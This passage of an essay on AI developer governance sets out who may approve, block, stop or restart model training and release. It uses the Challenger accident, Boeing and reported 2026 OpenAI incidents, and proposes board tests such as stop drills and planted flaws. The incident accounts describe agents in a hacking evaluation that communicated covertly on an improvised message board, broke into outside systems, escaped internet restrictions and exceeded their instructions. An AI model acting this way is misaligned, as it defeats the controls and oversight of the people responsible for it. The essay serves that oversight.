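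Trade secrets are the weakest reason for refusing access, since lawyers and financial auditors routinely see valuable secrets under confidentiality agreements. They are a better reason for limiting what reviewers publish. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but not a finding that is merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a jailbreak that anyone could copy, as long as the delay has an end date.

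### Who settles a disputed request

OpenAI's pilot has already led to a dispute over access. Apollo had planned to put six people inside the company for four months to study training, testing and internal use. In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had narrowed the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training", according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI called his complaint a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

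Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, and both sides may be reading the same terms differently in good faith. In its public description, OpenAI promised Apollo access to "selected" models and "relevant" training data, but didn't say who would select the models or what data counted as relevant. An agreement should name the models, training runs and log systems before the work begins.

Some requests will still come up later, because reviewers don't know what they need until they have started. Under Transluce's terms, OpenAI decides on these requests. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and the SSC, or directly to the SSC, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Publication gives OpenAI a reason to refuse less often, but it doesn't give the reviewer access to what OpenAI withheld.

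The team under review should never decide what reviewers can access. It has an interest in hiding bad results. Even an honest team that discarded a test because it thought the result was meaningless will see a request for that result as a waste of time. But the reviewer is supposed to judge whether the result was meaningless.

When an internal reviewer's request for access is disputed, the safety officer should decide after hearing from the team and the head of security. Outside reviewers should be able to appeal to a board committee that doesn't answer to management. Anyone who opposes a request on security grounds should have to propose a safer way of meeting it, such as a secure room. Decisions need deadlines, perhaps two working days for the officer and five for the committee, and the review period should pause until the dispute is settled. Without the pause, a dispute lasting ten working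 days would use up a third of a six-week review.

### The list to sign

Before giving an opinion, each reviewer should complete and sign the following list for their part of the evidence, then attach it to the opinion. They can answer "yes", "partly" or "no", and should mark anything outside their brief. A "no" narrows what the reviewer can honestly conclude, though the opinion may still be useful. If the gaps concern the main claims, the reviewer should decline to give an opinion, as Apollo did when it had too little time to assess Opus 4.6.

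| Access | The reviewer confirms having | If not, the opinion must state that |
|---|---|---|
| Version for deployment | Used the exact model, tools and safeguards, or checked a comparison with the tested version | It applies only to the tested version |
| Version without refusal training | Run the dangerous tasks on it, or read transcripts of such runs | The model's full ability is unknown |
| Raw transcripts | Chosen which ones to read, with no selection by the testers | The scores are the testers' own |
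| Recorded reasoning | Read the unedited text for the most important runs | The reviewer did not check it for signs that the model recognised the test or held back |
| Failed and discarded tests | Compared the reported tests with automatic records of every run, and read the reason for each omission | The results may be a favourable selection |
| Monitoring logs | Searched the logs from internal use, including alerts that nobody followed up | It covers behaviour in tests only |
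| Computing power | Repeated at least one important test with settings of the reviewer's choice | The reviewer checked the method but not the result |
| Staff | Spoken privately to at least two people who ran the tests, one of them chosen by the reviewer | It relies on documents alone |
| Refused requests | Listed every refusal or long delay, with the reason and the name of the person who decided | The list of gaps may be incomplete |

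## Setting out who may approve, block, stop and overrule

Somebody must have the power to act on the reviewers' signed opinions. An opinion that the model's full ability is unknown changes little if none of its readers can block deployment, or if three of them can and each expects another to do it. A developer should decide who holds these powers before anyone knows whose project they will delay.

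### Four decisions and who holds them

The arrangement below would suit a large developer that has a head of security, a board safety committee and a safety officer on the terms set out earlier. A smaller company can combine some of the jobs, but the person who approves a step should never be the only one who can block it.

| Decision | Advises | Approves | Can block | Can overrule a block | If nobody decides |
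|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue training, at the start of a large run and at preset checkpoints | Reviewers, including the author of the dissent report | Head of research | Safety officer; head of security | Chief executive, in writing, with a copy to the board committee the same day | The run pauses at the checkpoint |
| Deploy internally | Reviewers; teams that would use the model | Head of research | Safety officer; head of security | Chief executive and the chair of the board committee, together and in writing | Staff cannot use the model |
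| Release | Internal and outside reviewers; chief risk officer | Chief executive | Safety officer; board committee | For the officer's block, the chief executive and the board committee together; for the committee's block, only the full board | The model stays unreleased |
| Stop in an emergency | Nobody, if time is short | Any on-call responder, or the monitoring system by itself | Nobody | Nobody can cancel the stop, but the safety officer and head of security can jointly approve a restart | The activity stops after 30 minutes |

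Stopping a run is deliberately easier than restarting it, because a careless restart can do far more harm than a needless stop, which usually just wastes some computing time. One on-call engineer can stop a run, but restarting it takes two senior people.

Overruling a block gets harder from the first row to the third because mistakes get harder to undo. This ordering assumes that the training environment is sealed. A developer whose models have escaped from one, as OpenAI's did in July, should also apply the stricter rule for internal deployment to training.

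Some power to overrule is necessary, even though it weakens the safety officer. If nobody could overrule the officer, the company would have a strong reason to appoint someone who never objects. But the power should be hard to use. Suppose the officer blocks 60% of unsafe models, and a chief executive who can overrule alone reverses half of all blocks, unable to tell good ones from bad. Only 30% of unsafe models would then stay blocked. A chief executive who needs a second signature from someone outside management will probably overrule only when the decision is easy to defend.

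Anyone who blocks a model should write down within two working days what evidence would lift the block. Otherwise the team can't know whether to run another test, fix a safeguard or give up.

### What each extra veto buys

Giving more people a veto over releases can stop more unsafe models, but it can also block more safe ones. If each veto-holder catches 60% of unsafe models, one alone misses 40%, while three who judge independently miss only 6.4%. If each also wrongly blocks 10% of safe models, the three together block 27% of them (1 − 0.9³), because one objection is enough.

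The next table applies these rates to 100 models, of which five are unsafe.

| Independent vetoes | Unsafe models released, out of 5 | Safe models blocked, out of 95 | Safe models blocked by the latest veto for each unsafe one it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 9.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 18.1 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 25.7 | 16 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 32.7 | 36 |

Each additional veto-holder has fewer unsafe models left to catch but almost as many safe ones to wrongly block. If a week of delay costs $50 million, as in the earlier example, and a wrong block takes three weeks to clear up, the third veto costs about $2.4 billion for each unsafe model it stops, and the fourth about $5.4 billion. These costs are low if "unsafe" means that the model could help someone start a pandemic, but far too high if it means that the model is sometimes rude.

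These figures overstate the benefit of a third veto because veto-holders, like reviewers, can miss the same problems. If all three read the same two-page summary, they will all miss whatever it omits. But their needless worries may well differ: one might dislike the wording of a safeguard, while another might have had a bad experience with the testing software. In the worst case, three people with one summary miss 40% of unsafe models and still block 27% of safe ones.

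People may also take less care when others hold the same power. If each of the three catches only 25% of unsafe models because the other two are also looking, together they miss 42% (0.75³), slightly more than one careful person would.

Majority voting doesn't help much. If two of three independent people must object before a model is blocked, wrong blocks fall to about 3%, but the group misses 35% of unsafe models.

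Two vetoes per decision are therefore usually enough, as long as the holders rely on different evidence. For a training run, the safety officer can concentrate on the model's behaviour and the head of security on whether the environment would contain it. For a release, the board committee should receive the outside reviewer's opinion and the dissent report directly, or its veto will mostly duplicate the officer's. Anyone else with relevant knowledge can have the power to delay a decision rather than veto it. For example, if an outside reviewer who finds something new can hold a release for ten working days, a mistaken hold will delay it by no more than that.

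### Challenger and the burden of proof

A veto is worth little if its holder must first prove that a disaster will happen. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A rubber seal in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned NASA in a conference call about the seals. The forecast was below freezing, and the company recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch.

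NASA's booster managers attacked the recommendation, though one said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for a break in the call, during which a senior manager told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Four Thiokol managers then reversed the recommendation, although their engineers still opposed the launch. Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site refused to sign the new version, so a vice president in Utah signed it.

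The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the US president, found that the officials who made the final launch decision didn't know about the original recommendation or the engineers' continued opposition. Thiokol had something close to a veto that evening and gave it up. Participants later testified that the engineers had been required to show that the rocket would fail, which they couldn't do, whereas a contractor normally had to show that its rocket was ready to fly.

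Their evidence was stronger than it looked. The discussion centred on flights with damaged seals, which included a warm one at 75°F as well as the cold one at 53°F, so temperature didn't seem to matter much. The commission later added the flights without damage. It counted damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones is:

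$$\frac{\binom{20}{3}}{\binom{24}{7}} = \frac{1{,}140}{346{,}104} \approx 0.3\%$$

Even this calculation would not have proved that the seal would fail the next morning. But if NASA's managers had needed to show that the seal would hold, they could not have done so, because no shuttle had ever launched in such cold.

### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt off

OpenAI faced a much milder version of this problem in April 2025, when it prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company said in May that its automated tests had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the new version, but some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery at that stage, so the testers had no number to set against the favourable ones. The company released the update on 25 April.

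The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and acknowledged that releasing it had been a mistake, but did not name the person who had decided to release it.

Unlike the officials who launched Challenger, whoever made the decision at OpenAI knew about the doubts. They overruled the doubts because these were impressions, while the case for release had figures behind it. But users' approval was poor evidence against those doubts, since people tend to enjoy being flattered.

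OpenAI afterwards promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when the only evidence is an impression and the metrics look good. Taken literally, this could stop every release, because with enough testers someone will always feel uneasy. Under a workable version, a written doubt supported by at least one transcript would stay open until someone answered it with evidence on the same point, so user ratings would not have settled a doubt about flattery.

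### What OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke into parts of Hugging Face. The company's technical report shows that some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs more than six weeks earlier. The report's timeline lets us compare fairly clearly what each group knew and did.

| Date | Who | What they knew | What they did |
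|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team | An agent was using an improvised message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | Apparently did not alert the leaders in charge of incidents |
| 27 June | On-call responders | Suspicious network activity came from a hacking evaluation whose agents used the message board | Advised that stopping the evaluation was not required |
| 5–6 July | Incident responders and their leaders | An intruder had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service; the leaders did not know about the message board | Took the service offline, fixed known weaknesses and rebuilt it |
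| 7 July | Not named | The fixes were in place | Resumed the cyber evaluations |

No group had all the information. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, confirmed that the leaders handling the July outage were unaware of the agents' covert communication. WIRED noted that it was unclear why the staff who knew about it had not told them.

The advice of 27 June was understandable, because the evaluation measured hacking ability and suspicious network activity could easily have looked like part of the test. But advising that a stop was "not required" put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted one. Suppose that pausing an evaluation for a day costs $2 million and a serious escape costs $500 million. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an escape is above 0.4%, so even a responder who is 99% sure that an alert is harmless should pause.

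The restart on 7 July was at least as important. Agents were back on the public internet within about a day. If the person approving the restart had been required to read every recent alert about the same evaluation, they would probably have seen the responders' finding from ten days earlier and could have asked what the message board was for.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident. It promised clearer rules on when to raise a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. OpenAI also estimated that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. Its chief scientist said the company had not been using such monitoring on these evaluations because it had underestimated the model (cited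 in Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Better monitoring would help, but a monitoring tool did raise the alarm on 27 June, and the people who received it decided to carry on.

Not For Private Gain points out that it is not public whether the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) knew about any of the earlier problems. In its first disclosure on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that it was regularly briefing the committee on its new controls. By then it was too late for the committee to prevent the incident, though it could still influence the response.

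### Who ordered the pauses of August and September?

OpenAI then paused much of its most advanced work twice within about two months. The first pause followed partly from a rule the company had set in advance. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing development at that level. Failing to rule out the danger was enough to trigger restrictions, so the burden of proof lay with anyone who wanted to continue.

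OpenAI suspended internal activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

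Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly defended the slowdown. In remarks reported by Axios and quoted by Mowshowitz, he said that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" and that it was "a good time to slow down". Altman very likely agreed to the pause, but his public defense doesn't show that he ordered it, and OpenAI did not say who did.

Anthropic argued at the time that its guardrails prevent misbehaviour that might require such a pause. That is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

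On 20 September, an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and "subsequently" paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places the decision to halt development on or just after Friday 25 September. Hours earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that it was reviewing separate incidents in which its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching government websites.

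Other runs seem to have continued for about five days after the first one stopped, unless OpenAI discovered the escape late. The company's safety case had assumed that models in training could not reach the live internet. When that assumption failed in one run, every other run that relied on it lost part of its justification. 卜 reports that OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September call for a plan to pause all affected training immediately when a new problem could invalidate a safety case.

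Training resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). In a statement that Condon quotes, OpenAI had promised to wait until it was "confident" that it had additional safeguards. In its incident report, it had promised more specifically to check that the gap was closed and then have experts attack the system again before resuming. The second condition is much more useful because an auditor can check whether the attacks took place.

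OpenAI's statements about the September pause use "we" and don't name whoever ordered it. The name matters because an engineer who finds the next gap at midnight needs to know whom to call, and a board that wants to know why the wider pause took several days needs one person to ask.

### When nobody answers

Default rules matter most at night, during holidays, and when two executives each think the other is handling the problem. OpenAI now has two such rules for urgent alerts about its models. Under the first, staff paged about the most serious kind of alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The second, in the September guidelines, is an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

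The first rule could have helped on 19 July. OpenAI's security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. At 14:43, the agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from OpenAI's own systems. If staff had received an urgent page immediately and followed the 30-minute rule, they would have paused the evaluation about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

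Staff connected the alert to the hacking evaluation only later, so at first they may not have known which run to stop. A default rule should also cover cases where responders can't tell which run caused an urgent alert, requiring them to pause every run that could have caused it.

Acknowledging an alert should also require more than a click. Otherwise, a tired engineer could press "seen" and go back to sleep, which would satisfy an automatic rule without anyone investigating. The system should keep counting down until the engineer either pauses the run or records why the alert is false.

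Defaults work only if the equipment that carries them out works. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch failed in the September incident. OpenAI has since announced a central system, described in *Control Room*, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each job has to request permission as it generates more output, 凤凰网 reports, and the system refuses once someone has marked the job as stopped. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the system refuses every request. OpenAI's monitoring also stops work automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞.

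OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and false alarms add more. At $2 million a day, three needless two-hour pauses a week would cost about $500,000 a week. That is little compared with a $500 million escape, but frequent false alarms also teach people to ignore alerts. The safety officer should track how many urgent alerts are false and, if the number is high, have the monitoring improved rather than relax the deadline.

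Four more defaults are worth adopting:

- Silence never counts as approval. An email announcing that the launch will go ahead unless someone objects by Friday has no effect.
- An approval expires on its review date, or earlier if an assumption listed in the decision record fails.
- A block stays in place until its author lifts it or the right people overrule it. If the author doesn't respond to new evidence within five working days, the question goes to the people who can overrule.
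- If the people who could overrule a block are unavailable, the block stands.

Automatic stops are riskier for a model that the public already uses, because a hospital may depend on it and a sudden shutdown could hurt patients. The default should therefore be to switch off the dangerous function or move users to an older model, with a complete shutdown as the last resort. The company has to prepare and test that fallback before release, because 30 minutes is too short to build one.

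### A filled-in decision record

The safety officer should write a one-page record of every decision to continue training, deploy or release a model, complete it before the decision takes effect, and store it where nobody can alter it later. The example below is for a release of the invented model, and its names, dates and further results are also invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release version 3.1 to up to 5,000 paying customers, without internet access |
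| Date | 14 January 2027 |
| Conclusion | The model may have crossed the biological threshold. The release depends on the stronger safeguards. |
| Evidence relied on | The model solved 6 of 20 tasks in one attempt (95% interval 15% to 52%) and 8 of 20 in five attempts (22% to 61%). The threshold is 50%. Two outside teams attacked the safeguards for ten days and found one way round them. After a fix on 6 January, both teams confirmed that it no longer worked. |
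| Evidence missing | No task covered making or delivering a weapon. Reviewers checked 34 of 40 claims; the other six concern internet access. |
| Doubts | The model may have recognised the test. Reviewers read its reasoning on all 20 tasks and found no sign of this, which is weak evidence. |
| Dissent | N. Brandt, security engineer, wanted to wait for a 200-task test and saw a 40% chance that someone would defeat the safeguards within three months. The research team's estimate was 15%. The safety officer planned for 40% and added the conditions below. |
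| Conditions | Staff verify every customer's identity. The limit of 5,000 customers stays until the 200-task test is complete. On-call staff can switch off biology answers within five minutes. |
| Automatic suspension | Biology answers stop if an urgent alert remains unresolved for 30 minutes, or if anyone demonstrates a new way round the safeguards. |
| Blocks | The safety officer blocked the release on 4 January because of the flaw in the safeguards, and lifted the block on 12 January after the retest. Nobody overruled a block. |
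| Work relied on | T. Vega, biology tests; L. Marchetti, statistics; both outside teams' signed reports |
| Signatures | R. Adeyemi, safety officer, for the conclusion; P. Lindqvist, chief executive, for the release |
| Date for looking again | 15 April 2027, or within two working days of the 200-task result |

On the review date, the officer should write a new record and leave the old one unchanged. If Brandt was right about the safeguards, the board can then see who gave the better estimate, what the officer did about it, and whether the conditions limited the damage.

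## How a board can test whether the arrangement works

A company can complete a decision record for every release without anyone having read the evidence carefully. A board that sees only those records, or management's summary of them, can't tell a good review from a poor one, so directors need to examine the evidence themselves. American company law gives them a reason to do so, although its requirements are modest.

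### The duty of oversight

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts hold that directors have a duty of oversight, often called the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. Directors can breach it by making no real attempt to set up a system for reporting serious risks to them, or by consciously ignoring the warnings that such a system produces.

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand II v. Barnhill* (2019) applied this duty to Blue Bell, a company that makes only ice cream. Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* reports that a 2015 listeria outbreak killed three people and forced Blue Bell to recall all its products. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no process of its own for addressing food safety. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight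 Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the court let the case proceed, holding that nominal compliance with food regulations did not show that the board was monitoring safety. An AI developer's board that received no regular reports on safety evidence would be in a similar position, even if the company had filed every document that California requires.

Boeing's directors faced the same kind of claim after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In September 2021, Delaware's Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the case. The plaintiffs alleged that no board committee had direct responsibility for aircraft safety, that the board did not discuss the subject regularly, and that no rule required management to report safety problems to it. They also alleged that management's occasional reports contained mostly good news.

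As the law firm Weil (2021) noted, the court in that ruling thought it reasonable to assume that a document helpful to the directors did not exist if it was missing from the company's records. A director who questions the head of safety informally should therefore put the questions and answers in the minutes.

### Boeing's board after the reforms

The directors agreed to a settlement that included a $237.5 million payment to the company and far-reaching reforms. Morgan Zurn, the judge in that case, later considered how the reformed board had performed. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) reports that aircraft safety came up at every board meeting. A new Aerospace Safety Committee, made up of independent directors with relevant expertise, met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. It received reports on supplier defects, repairs, record-keeping and debris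 left inside aircraft. Boeing also aimed to tell directors about significant safety incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as reasonably practicable.

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off a Boeing 737 at 15,000 feet, and eight people suffered minor injuries. Workers repairing some rivets had removed four bolts and had not put them back. They had not recorded the removal, and they had closed the panel without a quality inspection.

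Shareholders sued again, and in August 2026 Zurn dismissed the case. The board had received plenty of reports and seen management working on the problems, and directors are not liable merely because a general risk led to an accident. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, conclude that such claims remain difficult to bring even after an event that makes headlines.

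Directors can therefore meet their legal duty while the controls they oversee are failing. Boeing's board, for example, learned that workers sometimes certified manufacturing steps incorrectly. In 2023, management reported that the problem had stayed "steady" since 2021 and that its efforts had not yet brought meaningful improvement. The report helped to show in court that management was paying attention, but it was also evidence that the controls weren't working.

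Delaware courts give directors wide discretion over business risks but no discretion to knowingly break the law. This limit matters more to AI developers now that skipping an approval promised in a published safety framework can break California law. A director who learns of a skipped approval and does nothing is in a worse legal position than one who backed an ambitious launch schedule.

### What OpenAI's directors learned about the Bing test

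Boeing's directors at least received regular reports, whereas OpenAI's directors reportedly learned by chance that one of the company's safety checks had failed. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint safety board to review AI systems before release. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without that board's approval before the model's public launch, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account summarised by the technology site Windows Central. An early sign of this had emerged in February 2023, when Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered Microsoft's Bing chatbot months before it became notorious elsewhere.

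One of OpenAI's independent directors heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had attended the meeting but had not mentioned the test. The Indian newspaper Madhyamam, drawing on an investigation by the *New Yorker*, identifies the director as Tasha McCauley and reports that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 but later confirmed it.

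According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one. These accounts rely on insiders in a bitter dispute, and Altman may remember the events differently. Still, a director could have settled the question in an hour by asking the joint board for its list of approvals.

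A board should care about a skipped safety review even if the model turns out to be harmless, because the next unreviewed model may not be. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, an expert witness, to assume that Sam Altman had released a model without a safety review and falsely said that it didn't need one. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, Schizer replied that a board cannot accept such conduct.

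### Six tests

A board could use the tests below to check the arrangement without relying on management's description of it. The number of working days is a rough guess for a large developer.

| Test | What to ask for | What a bad answer looks like | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trace one past decision | The original transcripts and every document between them and the signature | Staff can't find the transcripts, or someone signed before the review ended | 3 |
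| 2. Compare hours planned with hours spent | The review budget and time records for the last three decisions | There are no records, or every review took exactly the planned time | 1 |
| 3. Count delays, blocks and overrulings | A list covering two years, with the reason for each and what changed | The list is empty, or covers only minor products | 1 |
| 4. Interview reviewers without managers | Private conversations with at least four reviewers chosen by the board | Nobody can name a finding that changed a decision | 3 |
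| 5. Run a stop drill | An unannounced alert about a real training run, with the time of each response | The engineer on call looks for a manager to give permission | 2 |
| 6. Plant flaws in review material | A sealed list of the flaws and the reviewers' written comments | Reviewers approve the material and miss serious flaws | 7 |

The board should choose the decision, the reviewers and the date of the drill, because managers would offer their best examples. Part-time directors are unlikely to have the 17 days needed to run all six tests, but one experienced assistant who reports only to a board committee could run them twice a year in 34 working days.

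### From the transcript to the signature

Suppose the board traces the release of the hypothetical model that solved six of twenty dangerous tasks. The assistant reads the twenty transcripts, counts the successes and checks the automatic logs for unreported runs. The assistant then follows the score through the results table, the safety case, the reviewers' comments and the dissent report to the decision record, noting at each step whether the figure or its description changed. If the uncertainty interval is in the statistician's report but not in the chief executive's summary, the board can use these notes to find where it was dropped.

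The assistant should also start from an awkward piece of evidence, such as an old monitoring alert or a tester's complaint, and see how far it got. Working backwards from the signature reveals only evidence that somebody used. It might miss the warnings that OpenAI staff noticed before the Hugging Face incident, because the staff did not pass them on. Similarly, Boeing's manufacturing records contained nothing about the removal of the missing bolts, but someone who started with the rivet repair could have asked who opened the panel and where the record was.

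A successful trace proves only that the company handled one decision properly. Staff can also tidy a file if they know the board will ask for it. The assistant should therefore pick the decision at random and compare the documents with logs that staff can't alter.

### Hours, delays and the chance of a clean record

A review's total hours can hide a serious gap. Suppose the company planned a 200-hour review and the reviewers spent 120 hours. They used 74 of the 80 hours for checking claims, 18 of the 20 for the dissent report and 12 of the 20 for replies and meetings, but only 16 of the 80 for repeating key analyses. If each of the eight analyses takes ten hours, they could have completed only one. The board should ask who decided to skip the others and whether the decision-makers knew.

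Reviewers can fill in time records to match the plan, so it helps to compare those records with logs of which files each reviewer opened. Even accurate hours are a poor measure of the quality of the work, because an expert may need only two hours to find a problem that a tired colleague would miss in ten.

Delays are easier to count, but harder to interpret. Suppose a working review process would delay one release in five. If it judges each release independently, the chance that it delays none of twelve is:

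$$(1-0.2)^{12} \approx 7\%$$

The board of a company with twelve releases and no delays should therefore worry, but the record doesn't prove that the process is broken. The one-in-five rate is a guess, and if a working process would delay only one release in ten, it would produce the same clean record 28% of the time. A developer that finds problems early may also need few delays at the end, but it should be able to show what it found and fixed.

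Managers can improve the count of delayed or blocked releases without improving safety. They can hold back a few trivial updates for a day each, or pad the schedule to hide a two-week delay. A project team that hears a block is coming can withdraw its request so that no formal block is recorded. The board should therefore ask about every release whose date, safeguards or permitted users changed after the team first requested approval.

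The board should consider how often an officer has blocked a release together with how often the officer has been overruled. If nobody has overruled the officer, that may be because the officer is highly respected or because the officer has never blocked anything. An officer who has blocked three releases and been overruled each time has little power in practice, and the board should read the reasons in each case.

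### Reviewers and responders

Private interviews can reveal problems that don't appear in any file. Directors could ask each reviewer which check they wanted to make but couldn't, which of their findings last changed a decision, and what they think would happen to them if they blocked the next launch. Directors should also interview at least one reviewer who has left the company, since that person has less to lose by speaking openly.

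Such interviews are hard to keep anonymous when there are only a few reviewers. If the company has one virologist, any complaint about the virology evidence identifies that person. The directors can combine answers from several reviews before discussing them with management, unless the problem is urgent. If several reviewers use the same reassuring phrases, someone may have briefed them. Reviewers may also be sincerely satisfied only because they never saw the discarded tests.

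A stop drill tests whether people will use the powers that the company has given them. Without warning, and preferably at night, the assistant triggers an alert about a training run that the company can interrupt without serious loss. The assistant records when someone acknowledges the alert, when that person decides to stop the run, when the model's output stops, and who approves the restart. Even a system like OpenAI's Control Room, which is supposed to halt output within seconds, is little help if an engineer spends 50 minutes looking for someone to make the decision.

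At $2 million for each day of lost computing, a one-hour stop costs about $83,000, so four a year cost about $333,000. Responders must never assume that an alert is only a drill. They should stop the run first and then find out whether the alert was real.

A drill is usually easier than a real incident because the alert is clear, so some drills should use an ambiguous alert, like the one in June 2026 that did not lead OpenAI's responders to stop a hacking test. The board also learns little from a drill if managers find out the date and put their best engineer on call.

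### Ten planted flaws

Boeing already does something like the sixth test. In June 2022, Zurn notes, management told the Aerospace Safety Committee that it was expanding its "Gold Coin" programme, in which staff deliberately leave debris on an aircraft for inspectors to find. An AI developer can do the same with safety evidence. Suitable flaws include:

- four software crashes counted as failures by the model;
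- a result from an earlier version, labelled as the final version;
- a quotation that does not appear in the transcript it supposedly comes from;
- a run that appears in the logs but is missing from the results table;
- a higher capability threshold with no reason given for the change.

An internal auditor and an outside specialist could prepare ten flaws to plant in the safety evidence and give a sealed list of them to the chair of the board committee. The reviewers should know that the company runs such tests, but not when. The auditor must remove every planted flaw before anyone signs the real conclusion. If planting flaws in a live review is too risky, the auditor can alter the file of an old decision and give it to reviewers who didn't work on that decision.

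Suppose the reviewers find all ten. The lowest detection rate $d$ that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies:

$$d^{10} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad d \approx 0.74$$

If the reviewers find all ten planted flaws, the board can be 95% confident that they find at least 74% of flaws like these. If they find nine, the figure drops to about 61%. To show a rate of at least 90% with the same confidence, the board would have to plant 29 flaws and the reviewers would have to find them all.

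The board can also use the test to estimate how many real flaws remain, a method software engineers call error seeding. If the reviewers find six of the ten planted flaws and nine real ones, their detection rate is about 60%, which suggests about 15 real flaws in total (9 / 0.6). Six of those would still be in the safety case. The true number is probably higher, because real flaws tend to be subtler than planted ones.

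For the same reason, a perfect score doesn't prove that the reviewers would notice a mistake that nobody in the company has thought of. The score can also mislead if the planted flaws are too obvious or a friendly manager warns the reviewers. Reviewers could find every planted flaw by objecting to all 40 claims in the safety case, so the auditor should count false alarms too.

The test also measures only the reviews that take place. Gold Coin could not have revealed the missing bolts because nobody inspected the panel after workers closed it. A board also needs the trace to find skipped reviews.

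### Internal audit and reports from staff

Internal auditors are well placed to run these tests. The board should decide the head of audit's pay and dismissal, to keep the auditors independent of management. Few auditors can judge a biology transcript, so they'll need help from specialists, preferably from outside the company. Auditors also tend to check whether people followed the written procedure, so the board should ask them to report procedures that people followed but that didn't work, like Boeing's efforts to stop incorrect certifications. A small developer without an audit department could hire an outside auditor for a few weeks a year.

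Staff reports can reach the board much sooner than an audit, but the number of reports is a poor measure of safety. A fall can mean either that there are fewer problems or that staff have stopped trusting the system. On 7 December 2023, Boeing's management told the Aerospace Safety Committee that employees had used the company's "Speak Up" system less than in the previous year. The panel blew off four weeks later, though the two events may be unrelated.

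Directors can learn more by asking how long each investigation took, whether the investigator was independent of the people accused, and whether the employee who made the report was still at the company a year later. They can also test the reporting channel by having a trusted employee submit a fictional report and timing its path to a director. Trust matters particularly at OpenAI, which dismissed safety staff this autumn.

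### What the tests reveal about OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has used its power over releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, according to Not For Private Gain. Its requests for information or data before a final review had also ended up delaying models many other times. Kolter said there had been no pushback.

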